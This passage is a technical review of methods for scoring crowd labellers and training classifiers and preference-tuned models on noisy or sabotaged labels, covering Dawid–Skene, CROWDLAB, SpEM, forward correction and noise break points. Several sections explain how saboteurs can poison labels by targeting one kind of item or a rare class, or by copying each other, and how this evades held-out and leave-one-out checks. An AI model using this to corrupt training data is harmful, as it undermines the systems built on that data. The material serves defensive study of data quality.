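The Dawid–Skene model is fitted with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A labeller's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 1/3 for someone who answers at random. Someone who recognises ties but always reverses the better and worse answers also gets 1/3, so the average can't distinguish an inverting labeller from a random one, although the full matrix can.

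The model then infers the most probable label for each comparison, and the researchers drop the inferred ties because DPO needs a winner. Each remaining comparison gets a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable labellers agree. If *P* is the share of total reliability behind the first answer, leaving out anyone who answered "tie", the agreement and the weight are

*s* = 1 + *P* log<sub>2</sub> *P* + (1 − *P*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *P*)

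weight = ½ × (1 + tanh *s*).

A unanimous choice gets a weight of 0.88 and an even split gets 0.50. If three labellers with reliabilities of 0.7 outvote one with 0.5, the weight is 0.64. The weighting is mild, since the clearest comparison counts less than twice as much as the most disputed one.

The researchers tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with and without these changes. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two automatic benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

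| Model and dataset | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with reliabilities | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Across these and two other tuning methods, 32 of 36 win rates rose, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest gains came with SimPO, which worked poorly on HelpSteer2. It cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before tuning to 6.1%. Adding reliabilities raised this to 26.1%, still below the rate before tuning.

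Most of the benefit came from inferring the labels. Llama trained on MultiPref scored 45.4% on Arena-Hard with only the inferred labels and 42.5% with only the weights, which was slightly below ordinary DPO. Inference also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so the model trained on fewer but clearer comparisons. Dropping the comparisons that labellers had said they were least confident about gave 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain.

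The study is weaker evidence about finding bad labellers. Huang and colleagues traced the lowest reliabilities in MultiPref, those below 0.4, mainly to people with very few labels. HelpSteer2 has no labeller IDs, so the researchers treated all first labels as one person's, all second labels as another's, and so on. The improvement there may come more from removing disputed comparisons than from identifying unreliable people.

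### Is there one true preference?

Huang and colleagues state that they assume a true preference exists for each comparison. The Bradley–Terry methods rely on the same assumption when they give each answer a single reward. This assumption is reasonable for the photographs, since one person is older, but much less so for chatbot answers. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models to individual labellers, points out that pooling everyone's choices fits an average labeller who may not match any actual person.

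Suppose 60% of labellers like short answers and 40% like detailed ones, and everyone chooses carefully. For the first group, a short answer has a reward 2 higher than a detailed one, and for the second group it is 2 lower. Plain Bradley–Terry would estimate that people prefer the short answer 58% of the time, which is correct for the group as a whole. A model that also estimates each labeller's reliability can fit the individual labels better by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority −1. It reverses the minority's choices, counts them as further votes for short answers, and estimates that a reliable labeller prefers the short answer 88% of the time. The labels would look the same if the minority were adversaries.

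If a majority and a minority of raters agreed about accuracy as strongly as they disagreed about length, and half the comparisons concerned each, the minority's estimated reliability would be close to zero. The model would then give almost no weight to any of their judgements, including their sound ones about accuracy. Fleisig and colleagues found a similar problem with spam filters, which often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

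One person's preferences may not fit a single set of rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review of preference learning, describes cycles in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality matters in each comparison. No three rewards can reproduce that order, so a reliability model has to treat at least one of the choices as an error. The review also cites a proof that choices between two answers can't, in general, identify the different types of labeller in a crowd. Identifying them requires people to rank three or more answers.

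### Checking labellers against themselves

Checking labellers against an expert is also difficult when careful people disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a labeller who considers a comparison carefully with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin. If 70% of careful people would choose the first answer, a careful labeller and a careful expert agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin-tosser. You would need about 650 such comparisons to tell the two labellers apart with a 2% error rate each way. On three of four real datasets, the researchers calculated that even an ideal expert check would take roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per labeller, so a company that could afford this might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

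They propose giving the same person some comparisons twice. If a careful labeller changes their mind with probability δ/2, the chance that the two labels match is

½ + ½ × *q* × (1 − δ).

If a careful labeller changes their answer to a repeated comparison 5% of the time, they will almost never fail a test that repeats 20 comparisons and requires 15 matching answers. A labeller who answers at random matches half the time and passes only 2% of the time. Telling a labeller who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time would take roughly 100 repeats.

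This test measures only whether each rater is consistent, so it doesn't penalise careful raters with minority preferences. But a saboteur who always picks the worse answer would also pass, as would someone who copies from a chatbot that gives the same verdict both times. Someone who always clicks on the left would pass too, unless you swap the answers the second time.

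## Training a classifier on labels that include suspects

Once you have scored the labellers, you can drop the worst ones, weight labels by each labeller's reliability, reverse the labels of people who are usually wrong, or estimate each labeller's errors while training the classifier. Dropping people who label at random is harmless, but dropping people who are usually wrong wastes the evidence in their answers.

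*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) automates the first option with SpEM, a version of EM that initially treats every labeller as a suspect. SpEM pulls each labeller's estimated sensitivity and specificity towards a sum of 1, the value for a spammer. The pull grows stronger as the sum gets closer to 1, and SpEM drops anyone for whom the pull exceeds a threshold. It keeps labellers who invert their labels, because their sums are well below 1.

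In simulations with 5 good labellers, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM found about 90% of the spammers. Ordinary EM found about 40% when the researchers flagged anyone whose estimated sum was within 0.05 of 1. SpEM's final labels were only slightly more accurate because EM already gives spammers little weight, so the main benefit of dropping spammers is that you can stop paying them.

### Weights that can be negative

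As in the item-dependent model described earlier, each labeller's answer makes a contribution to the classifier's log odds that the true label is 1, and an inverting labeller's answer counts in reverse. Raykar and colleagues also allow for people who are more accurate on one class than on the other. If α is the labeller's sensitivity and β their specificity, the contribution is

- ln(α / (1 − β)) if they answered 1
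- ln((1 − α) / β) if they answered 0.

The labeller's weight is the difference between the two, which is ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(β/(1 − β)).

| Labeller | Sensitivity, specificity | Contribution of a 1 | Contribution of a 0 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8, 0.9 | 2.08 | −1.50 | 3.58 |
| Random | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverting | 0.2, 0.3 | −1.25 | 0.98 | −2.23 |

Suppose the classifier gives a scan a 30% chance of showing cancer, which is log odds of −0.85. The honest labeller answers 1 and the other two answer 0, so a majority vote would give "no cancer". The formula gives −0.85 + 2.08 + 0 + 0.98 = 2.21, or a 90% chance of cancer. Dropping the inverting labeller would lower this to 77%.

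Reversing a suspect's labels is riskier than dropping them when the estimate of the suspect's accuracy is poor. If you mistake an honest labeller for an inverter, reversing their labels turns good evidence into bad, whereas dropping them only loses it. It is therefore safer to drop suspects who have given only a few labels, since their accuracy is hard to estimate.

### Training the classifier and scoring the labellers together

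You could estimate the true labels first and train a classifier on them afterwards. Raykar and colleagues do both at once:

1. For each item, take the share of labellers who answered 1 as the first estimate of the probability that the true label is 1.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each labeller's sensitivity and specificity, as in ordinary EM.
3. Train the classifier on the same probabilities. If a program accepts only definite labels, an item with a probability of 0.8 can go in as eight copies labelled 1 and two labelled 0.
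4. For each item, combine the classifier's prediction with the labellers' answers, using the formula above. The results replace the probabilities from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

This method differs from Dawid–Skene in step 4, where the classifier's prediction for each scan replaces the overall class frequency. Clear labels on one scan therefore help to determine the labels of similar scans.

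Raykar and colleagues tested joint training on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, all with biopsy results, using labels from five simulated radiologists (two experts and three novices). The classifier's AUC was 0.913 with joint training, 0.882 with majority vote and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. In a separate comparison, joint training reached 0.905, while estimating the labels first and then training reached 0.884. These figures are inflated because the simulated radiologists made exactly the kind of errors that the method assumes, and the researchers measured AUC on the training images.

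A second test used real labels from four radiologists on 75 breast MRI lesions. A classifier trained on 74 of the lesions predicted the diagnosis of the remaining one, and this was repeated for every lesion. The AUC was 0.879 with joint training, 0.828 with training on majority-vote labels and 0.909 with training on biopsy results. This is better evidence, although the sample is small.

### Neural networks

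Most current neural-network versions use a technique called forward correction. The network predicts the true label, and a confusion matrix for each labeller converts this into a prediction of what that person would answer:

P(labeller *j* answers *l* | *x*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(*c* | *x*) × *M*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *l*).

Training adjusts the network and the matrices to maximize the probability of the labels people gave. Afterwards you keep only the network.

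Suppose the network gives a scan a 90% chance of showing cancer. The inverting labeller in the table would answer 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25, so the network and matrix together predict an answer of 0 with probability 0.75. Training on a 0 from this labeller therefore doesn't lower the network's estimate, whereas it would if training treated the label as correct.

The versions differ mainly in how they represent errors. Crowd Layer (2018) learns a separate matrix for each labeller. CoNAL (2021) learns a set of confusions that all labellers share, plus each labeller's departures from it. Annot-Mix (2024) also trains on blends of items and labellers, which discourages the network from memorising individual labels.

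*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets with real human labels. Some versions kept only a wrong label for each item that had received one, which raised the error rate to as much as 87%. Majority vote consistently ranked worst, while Annot-Mix, Geo-Reg-F and Coin-Net consistently did well. The last two add penalties to help determine the confusion matrices. Many of the other rankings depended on settings such as the learning rate, and tuning these settings moved one method from ninth place to first on a set of news articles.

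In November 2026, Wullschleger and colleagues reported less favourable results from six datasets. Annot-Mix again had the best F1 scores overall, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often its predictions were right. No method significantly beat majority vote on both F1 and calibration. The researchers didn't tune the settings, which may have lowered some methods' scores. Poor calibration matters if you also want to score the labellers, because an overconfident classifier makes anyone who disagrees with it look worse than they are.

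*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict each person's own labels instead of correcting them towards one truth. The network learns a short list of numbers for each labeller, which determines the parts of an image it gives most weight to when predicting that person's answer. This suits questions such as how happy a street looks, but the method cannot tell a saboteur from someone with unusual taste. For one of their datasets, the researchers hired 15 students and removed two for careless work before training.

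### When each item has only one label

Most methods described so far compare people who labelled the same items. If each item has only one label, the majority vote is that label, and EM estimates that every labeller is perfectly accurate. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, use a classifier in place of the missing labellers. They train it on the raw labels, then treat its predictions as the truth to estimate each labeller's error rates. From these rates they calculate the probability of each possible true label for each item, and retrain the classifier on those probabilities. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

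A classifier can help identify unreliable labellers even when it is trained on their labels. Suppose 20 of 100 labellers are always right and the other 80 choose among ten labels at random. Only 28% of the labels are correct, but each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 8%. The correct label is therefore still the most common one for every kind of image, so a classifier that learns general patterns can find it. The good labellers will then agree with the classifier far more often than the random ones, who will match it about 10% of the time.

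Khetan and colleagues simulated crowds of this kind labelling 50,000 small photographs. Their classifier, trained on one label per photograph, did nearly as well as one trained with knowledge of every labeller's true error rates.

The gain is much smaller when each item has many labels. They also used real labels for 35,000 photographs, in which about nine people per photograph had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. The classifier's F1 score was 0.451 with their method, 0.447 with EM and 0.433 with majority vote. It was 0.512 when they trained the classifier on the dataset's final, corrected labels.

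They also prove that, for binary labels and a large enough fixed budget, the best way to train an accurate classifier is to label as many items as possible once each, provided every labeller is right at least 82.5% of the time. For someone worried about sabotage, the drawback is that no two labellers label the same item, so they can't be compared directly and the classifier is the only check.

### Combining labels with held-out predictions

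Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine both sources of evidence. They first train a classifier on the majority-vote labels using cross-validation. This means splitting the items into, say, five parts and training five copies of the classifier, each on four of the parts. Each copy then predicts the labels of the part it has not seen. The final probabilities for an item are a weighted average of this held-out prediction and the labellers' answers:

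*p* = (*w*<sub>M</sub> × *p*<sub>M</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub> × *p*<sub>j</sub>) / (*w*<sub>M</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>M</sub> is the classifier's prediction. A person's answer becomes a set of probabilities, *p*<sub>j</sub>, by giving their chosen label the average rate at which labellers match the majority and dividing the rest equally among the other labels. The weights are

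*w*<sub>j</sub> = 1 − (1 − *s*<sub>j</sub>) / (1 − *A*)

*w*<sub>M</sub> = [1 − (1 − *A*<sub>M</sub>) / (1 − *A*)] × √(average number of labels per item),

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is how often labeller *j* agrees with others on the same items and *A*<sub>M</sub> is how often the classifier matches the majority. *A* is how often you would match the majority by always giving the most common label.

Suppose two labels are equally common, so *A* is 0.5, and items have four labels on average. If the classifier matches the majority on 90% of items, its weight is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Suppose also that the labellers agree with one another 80% of the time, which gives each a weight of 0.6, and match the majority 85% of the time. If the classifier gives a scan a 90% chance of showing a tumour and two people answer "no tumour", the weighted average still gives a 58% chance of a tumour. If four people answer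 "no tumour", it falls to 45%, and they outvote the classifier.

The averaged probability of a label is also its quality score, so each "no tumour" label scores 0.42 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. A labeller's score combines the average quality of their labels with how often those labels match the final ones.

Goh and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs with known true labels. The table shows how many times more often the majority label was wrong among the 100 photographs with the lowest quality scores than among randomly chosen ones.

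| Labels per photograph | Classifier | Labellers' agreement | Dawid–Skene | Classifier alone | CROWDLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Weaker | 9.8 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| 1 to 5 | Stronger | 7.6 | 20.1 | 29.3 | 32.0 |
| About 50 | Weaker | 44.2 | 39.7 | 19.5 | 44.2 |
| About 50 | Stronger | 43.4 | 39.7 | 21.1 | 48.7 |

The classifier is most useful when labels are scarce. With about 50 labels per photograph, simple agreement did much better than the classifier alone, and CROWDLAB did little or no better than simple agreement. On another version of the data, with labels mostly from the least accurate labellers, the classifier alone did slightly better than CROWDLAB on this measure.

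Goh and colleagues got only slightly worse results when they replaced each labeller's individual weight with a single weight for the whole crowd. Most of the benefit came from balancing the classifier against the number of labels on each item. But the labellers were mostly competent people making honest mistakes, and individual weights should matter more when some labellers are spammers.

*Improve Consensus Labels for Multiannotator Data*, a demonstration by the software company Cleanlab, uses about 300 artificial items with three possible labels and 50 simulated labellers, five of whom are right only about 35% of the time. CROWDLAB gave those five the lowest scores and raised the accuracy of the final labels from 90.5% to 97.6%. This is an easy test because the items fall into three clusters that a simple classifier can separate fairly well.

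### Can a corrupted classifier vouch for the people who corrupted it?

All these methods are open to the objection that they are circular. The classifier learned from the suspects' labels, so its agreement with them may not show that they are reliable. It may agree because it memorised their labels or because it learned a false rule from them, and held-out predictions prevent only agreement due to memorisation.

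A large neural network can memorise random labels. If it does, its predictions on those items will match each labeller's answers, and every labeller will look perfect. A network trained without an item cannot have memorised its labels, and it cannot predict random labels better than chance. Held-out predictions therefore work well for detecting random labellers. Khetan and colleagues' proof assumes fresh items in each round, but their algorithm compares labellers with predictions on the training items themselves, so it relies on the network not memorising much.

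False rules are harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 comments have one label each, and 200 of them are abusive comments about a particular politician. Saboteurs label 60% of all the comments. They label abuse of this politician "harmless" and everything else correctly, while the honest labellers make no mistakes. With five-fold cross-validation, each copy of the classifier trains on about 160 of the 200 comments, about 96 of them labelled "harmless". If it can't tell these comments apart, it will predict "harmless" for all of them, including those it has never seen. The saboteurs' labels will then match the classifier's predictions on every comment, and the honest labellers' labels will match on only 80%.

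If the saboteurs had labelled 40% of the comments, the classifier would have learned the correct rule and the percentages would be reversed. If they had instead labelled their 60% of the comments at random, about 70% of all the labels would still have been right, and the classifier would probably have exposed them. Held-out prediction therefore works only if the correct label is the most common one within each kind of item the classifier can recognise. A small group can violate this condition by labelling mainly the items it wants to corrupt. Labels copied from a language model may also violate it, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar items.

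Ordinary human errors seem to do much less damage. On the photographs with the least accurate labellers, who averaged 90.9% accuracy, Goh and colleagues' stronger classifier was 94.0% accurate after training on majority-vote labels and 94.8% after training on the true ones. But the classifier had already learned from a large collection of other labelled photographs, so part of its knowledge didn't come from these labellers.

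Herde and colleagues similarly found that choosing their methods' settings with crowd labels worked nearly as well as choosing them with the true labels. They cite a proof that accuracy on noisy labels is a reliable guide if errors depend only on the true class and the correct label is the most common one for each class. They also cite research that found this accuracy can be misleading when errors are concentrated in particular kinds of item.

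Wullschleger and colleagues tested what happens when everyone makes the same mistake. On two datasets, they picked 10% of the training items at random and shifted all the labels on each one, so that the labellers agreed as much as before but on a wrong answer. Only one method memorised fewer of the false labels than majority vote and also predicted new items better, though its improvement on new items was not statistically significant. That method starts with easy items and adds harder ones as the classifier improves. Because the altered items were chosen at random, held-out predictions might have caught many of them, but the researchers didn't test this.

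Cross-validation by item can also miss errors by prolific labellers. The copy of the classifier that checks a person's label for an item was not trained on that label, but it was trained on their labels for similar items. If they supplied most of the labels for one kind of item, the classifier can therefore learn their errors and agree with them. You can prevent this by scoring each person with a separate copy trained without any of their labels. To catch colluders this way, you would have to leave out the whole group's labels, so you would need to know whom to suspect.

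## How classifier accuracy falls as the share of adversaries grows

A few adversaries usually do a classifier little harm, because the correct label remains the most common one. How many it can withstand depends on what they do. Suppose honest labellers are right 80% of the time on a two-way question, while a share *s* of the crowd inverts its labels and is right only 20% of the time. The probability that an average label is right is then

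0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.2 × *s* = 0.8 − 0.6*s*,

which reaches 50%, or chance, when half the crowd inverts. If the same share labels at random, the average is 0.8 − 0.3*s*, which reaches chance only when no honest labellers are left.

The table shows how often a majority vote of nine such labellers is right. The last column shows how often the vote is right if the adversaries are identified and removed first, and a coin flip breaks any ties.

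| Adversaries among the nine | Vote with inverting adversaries | Vote with random adversaries | Vote after dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 86.9% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 39.2% | 81.1% | 89.6% |

Majority voting amplifies the advantage of whichever side is larger. With four inverters, individual labels are right 53% of the time on average, and the majority vote is right 61% of the time. With five, these figures fall to 47% and 39%. Reversing the inverters' labels instead of dropping them would restore the vote's accuracy to 98.0% in every row.

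If honest labellers have accuracy *h* and adversaries have accuracy *a*, average accuracy falls to chance when the adversaries' share of the crowd reaches (*h* − 0.5) / (*h* − *a*). This break point is one half only when adversaries are wrong as often as honest labellers are right. Adversaries who are always wrong need to make up only 37.5% of the crowd if honest labellers are 80% accurate, and 17% if they are 60% accurate. Hard questions are therefore much easier to sabotage, because honest labellers are less accurate on them.

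Questions with more possible labels can be harder to sabotage. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that when errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, a neural network with enough data can still learn the best possible classifier until the error rate reaches (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* labels. This limit is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. With ten labels and honest labellers who are right 80% of the time, adversaries who each pick a wrong label at random would have to make up 87.5% of the crowd to stop the network from learning that classifier. If they all agree on the same wrong label for each class, about 44% is enough.

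### What a noisy label is worth

Below the break point, wrong labels mainly make a classifier slower to learn. If the two labels are coded as +1 and −1 and a share *e* of them are wrong, the errors multiply the average label in any group of similar items by 1 − 2*e*, because a share 1 − *e* keep their sign and a share *e* change it. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) applies this to a simple classifier that compares the average features of the two classes. Random errors shrink the difference between the classes by the same factor, but the classifier's decisions stay the same as long as *e* is below one half.

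That result assumes unlimited data. With only *n* labels, chance moves the average by roughly 1/√*n*, so a signal that has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2*e* takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to detect. Each label is therefore worth roughly (1 − 2*e*)² of a label that is always correct.

For example, if a quarter of the crowd inverts its labels, 35% of all labels are wrong and each label is worth 0.3² = 0.09. If you find and drop the inverters, the remaining three-quarters of the labels are worth 0.6² = 0.36 each, or 0.27 per original label. If you reverse their labels instead, every label is worth 0.36. The next table gives the same calculation for other shares.

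| Adversaries' share | Inverting, nothing done | Random, nothing done | Either kind dropped | Inverting, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

If a quarter of the labellers invert their labels, you need four times as many labels to learn as much as you would from an honest crowd, and if 40% do, you need 25 times as many. If half do, no number of labels is enough unless you can tell the labellers apart.

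*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives the same rule for decision trees, which sort items into small groups and give each group its most common label. To choose the right label for a group with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ² × (1 − 2*e*)²)

labels, where ρ is the difference between the shares of the two true labels in the group. If 80% of a group truly belongs to one class and you accept a 5% risk of error, the formula gives 17 correct labels, or 185 labels if 35% of them are wrong. The paper warns that these bounds are loose and that far fewer labels are usually enough in practice.

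Any learning method that doesn't know who gave which label needs more labels as the share of wrong ones approaches one half. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) considers two possible classifiers that disagree on some share of items. When labels are wrong at random, any method for deciding which classifier is correct has at least a 25% chance of error in the worst case if the number of labels is below a certain limit. For classifiers that disagree on 10% of items, the limit is about 27 labels if 35% of labels are wrong and about 250 if 45% are. When the share of wrong labels, *e*, is near one half, the limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

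### When dropping suspects costs more than it saves

The table assumes that you identify every adversary and nobody else. Suppose 25 of 100 labellers are inverters and you drop 20 people, of whom 15 are inverters and 5 are honest. The value per original label rises from 0.09 to 0.16, well short of the 0.27 for perfect detection. Dropping 20 people at random would lower the value from 0.09 to 0.07.

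Dropping labellers is harder to justify when there are few adversaries. With 5 inverters among 100 labellers, the classifier's accuracy is 0.292 if nobody is dropped. Dropping 20 labellers lowers it to 0.288, even if they include all five inverters, because losing the 15 honest labellers reduces accuracy slightly more than removing the inverters raises it.

An experiment that removed suspect items instead of suspect labellers had a similar result. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested two filters on RuCoLA, a collection of 8,524 Russian sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The filters flagged 14% to 18% of the sentences. Removing these made the classifier worse, although its score was still 0.014 to 0.017 higher than after removing sentences at random. The filters were therefore better than chance at choosing what to remove, but losing the data hurt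 the classifier more than removing the errors helped it.

Reversing or modelling a suspect's errors avoids this loss if those errors are estimated well. That is why removing prolific inverters made EM less accurate in the earlier simulations.

### Errors aimed at particular items

The (1 − 2*e*)² rule assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the item or its true class, and that errors are independent of one another. A saboteur can do far more damage by breaking the first assumption. If one recognisable kind of item makes up 3% of the data and honest labellers are right 80% of the time, adversaries who are always wrong need 37.5% of the labels on those items, or about 1.1% of all labels, to make the wrong answer the most common one.

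Reversing labels in only one direction also does more damage than reversing them in both. Suppose 10% of comments are abusive, and labellers mark 55% of those as harmless but label everything else correctly. Although 94.5% of the labels are right, a classifier that learns them perfectly will call every comment harmless, because even a comment that is certain to be abusive has only a 45% chance of being labelled abusive.

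*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. Changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the total, made the classifier mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time, compared with about 0% before. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data. Getting every item in a class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the items, so sabotage is harder to notice when it targets a rarer class.

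This effect is surprisingly large, since the 48 labels were only about a sixth of the truck labels. Flipping a sixth of them should tip the classifier towards "car" only for recordings it would otherwise rate as less than 60% likely to be trucks. That doesn't easily explain an almost complete collapse, so I wouldn't assume that other classifiers are equally fragile. But the experiment shows that a serious attack can go unnoticed when only overall accuracy is measured.

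You can correct errors that depend only on the true class if you know how common they are. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) does this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let σ<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a label is wrong when the true label is 1, and σ<sub>0</sub> the probability when it is 0. When an item has the label 1, the corrected loss is

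[(1 − σ<sub>0</sub>) × (loss if the truth is 1) − σ<sub>1</sub> × (loss if the truth is 0)] / (1 − σ<sub>0</sub> − σ<sub>1</sub>),

and the formula for a label of 0 swaps the two classes. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss you would have calculated from the true labels. If σ<sub>1</sub> is 0.3 and σ<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, a label of 1 counts as 1.5 times the ordinary loss for a true 1, minus 0.5 times the loss for a true 0.

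The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a spammer. As this value approaches zero, the corrections become very large and amplify chance variation. The formula can't correct errors aimed at one kind of item within a class, such as abuse of a particular politician, because the error rate for those items differs from the rate for the rest of the class.

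### The attack that the leave-one-out score misses

Subramanian and colleagues (2016) also measured the trained classifier's AUC on the two medical datasets and the three UCI datasets, varying the number of simulated labellers and the probability that each would flip the true label. The AUC fell considerably only when a large proportion of the labellers consistently flipped the true label.

If enough labellers consistently invert their labels, the model can mistake them for the honest ones. The classifier would then rank the items in exactly the opposite order, so an AUC that would have been 0.9 would be 0.1.

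The leave-one-out score does not detect this attack, because a labeller who always flips the truth scores no higher than an honest one. A team that relied on the score to protect a classifier would miss these labellers while looking for others.

The results are encouraging for random labellers, but the paper gives no exact AUC figures and doesn't compare the method with majority vote or with removing the suspected labellers. Some of the simulated "adversaries" were actually helpful, since a labeller who flips 20% of labels is right 80% of the time.

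### Recent experiments with random labellers

*Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of random labellers in very small training sets. Classifiers learned to sort images into four classes from one, three or five examples of each, and three, five or seven simulated labellers labelled every example. Each labeller had a 10% chance of being an expert and a 10% to 40% chance of labelling at random. The rest were right 50% to 80% of the time. Average label accuracy therefore fell from about 64% to about 52% as the share of random labellers rose.

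All the methods tended to become less accurate as the share of adversaries grew. The table shows the percentage of new images that each method classified correctly, averaged over the four shares and all the training-set sizes.

| Method | Handwritten characters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.6 | 48.1 |
| Dawid–Skene | 85.8 | 49.5 |
| Crowd Layer | 82.7 | 44.8 |
| New method, clean practice labels | 75.8 | 44.9 |
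| New method, noisy practice labels | 89.2 | 54.2 |

All five methods were first trained on other image classes with correct labels. For the last row, the researchers corrupted those labels by simulating labellers, a fifth of whom answered at random. Without this initial training, modelling each labeller's errors while training the classifier did worse than a simple vote, probably because there were too few labels to estimate the errors reliably.

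Adding more labels per item helped at least as much as using a better method. With three handwritten examples per class, going from three labellers to seven raised the majority-vote version's accuracy from 82.5% to 94.3%, while the new method reached 88.5% with three labellers. Teams that can't afford more labels may gain from the rehearsal, but it requires similar data with known answers.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (June 2026) simulated a crowd of five experts, five mediocre labellers and two adversaries. With three labels per item, majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% when mediocre labellers replaced the adversaries. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2% with the adversaries and 88.7% without them. The adversaries therefore lowered the accuracy of the training labels by about four percentage points under majority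 vote, but only half a point under Dawid–Skene. A classifier trained on these labels may lose less accuracy if it averages over many similar items.

Modelling labellers' errors can also make a classifier worse when nobody has added any adversaries. On Dopanim, the dataset of lookalike animals, Wullschleger and colleagues found that a classifier trained with Crowd Layer had an F1 score of 0.708, compared with 0.798 for one trained on majority-vote labels. Annot-Mix scored 0.814, Dawid–Skene 0.819 and training on the true labels 0.909. On CIFAR10N, Dawid–Skene scored 0.905, slightly below the 0.914 from majority vote, while Annot-Mix scored 0.931, close to the 0.933 from the true labels.

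In a separate test with artificial data, Wullschleger and colleagues generated labels of which about 45% were wrong. Their methods beat the best existing one when each item had enough labels, but the test favoured them because the errors followed exactly the model the methods are based on.

Real error rates can be far higher than that. In one version of the film reviews that Herde and colleagues used for their comparison, 63.4% of the labels were wrong on a question with two possible answers, which is well past the break point. Their overall ranking, which puts majority vote last, averages over mild and extreme versions, and they acknowledge that this hides the effect of the noise level.

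Language models have received less attention. *REALM* (2026) proposes estimating each labeller's expertise while fine-tuning a language model, because ordinary fine-tuning treats all labels as equally reliable, so the model learns the weaker labellers' mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports Li and Sen's finding that wrong labels harm fine-tuned language models more than grammatical errors or typos do. However, Li and Sen didn't vary the pattern of wrong labels, so their results can't show whether a model withstands random errors better than targeted ones. For models that learn rewards from comparisons, Shejole and colleagues found that estimating reliability protected against added spammers on both text passages and the photographs of faces.

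### Copied labels

The clearest figures for colluders come from older studies. *Max-MIG* (2019) began with five simulated specialists, each with different weaknesses, who labelled 50,000 small photographs from ten classes. It then added either five labellers who called every photograph an airplane or five who copied one of two specialists. A second experiment began with ten weak labellers, each right 20% of the time.

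The next table gives the accuracy of the trained classifiers. AggNet is a neural-network version of Raykar and colleagues' joint training method, so it assumes that labellers err independently.

| Crowd | AggNet | Max-MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| With five constant labellers | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| With five copiers | 63.9% | 86.7% |
| Ten weak labellers | 70.2% | 70.2% |
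| With fifteen constant labellers | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| With two copiers | 38.3% | 67.6% |

Two copiers among twelve weak labellers nearly halved AggNet's accuracy, even though their labels were no worse than those of the people they copied. Like other methods that assume labellers make errors independently, AggNet gives too much weight to the mistakes that a copier and the original share. Labellers who always gave the same answer did less harm because AggNet can learn to ignore them.

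Max-MIG avoids the problem by training two predictors together, one on the photographs and one on the labels. It rewards them for agreeing when the photograph and labels belong together and penalises them for agreeing when the two are mismatched, much like a peer-prediction score. Labellers who copy each other therefore don't raise the score unless the photograph also supports their labels. The method assumes that labels depend on the photograph only through its true class. Colluders break this assumption if they mislabel one recognisable kind of photograph, and the first predictor can then learn their rule.

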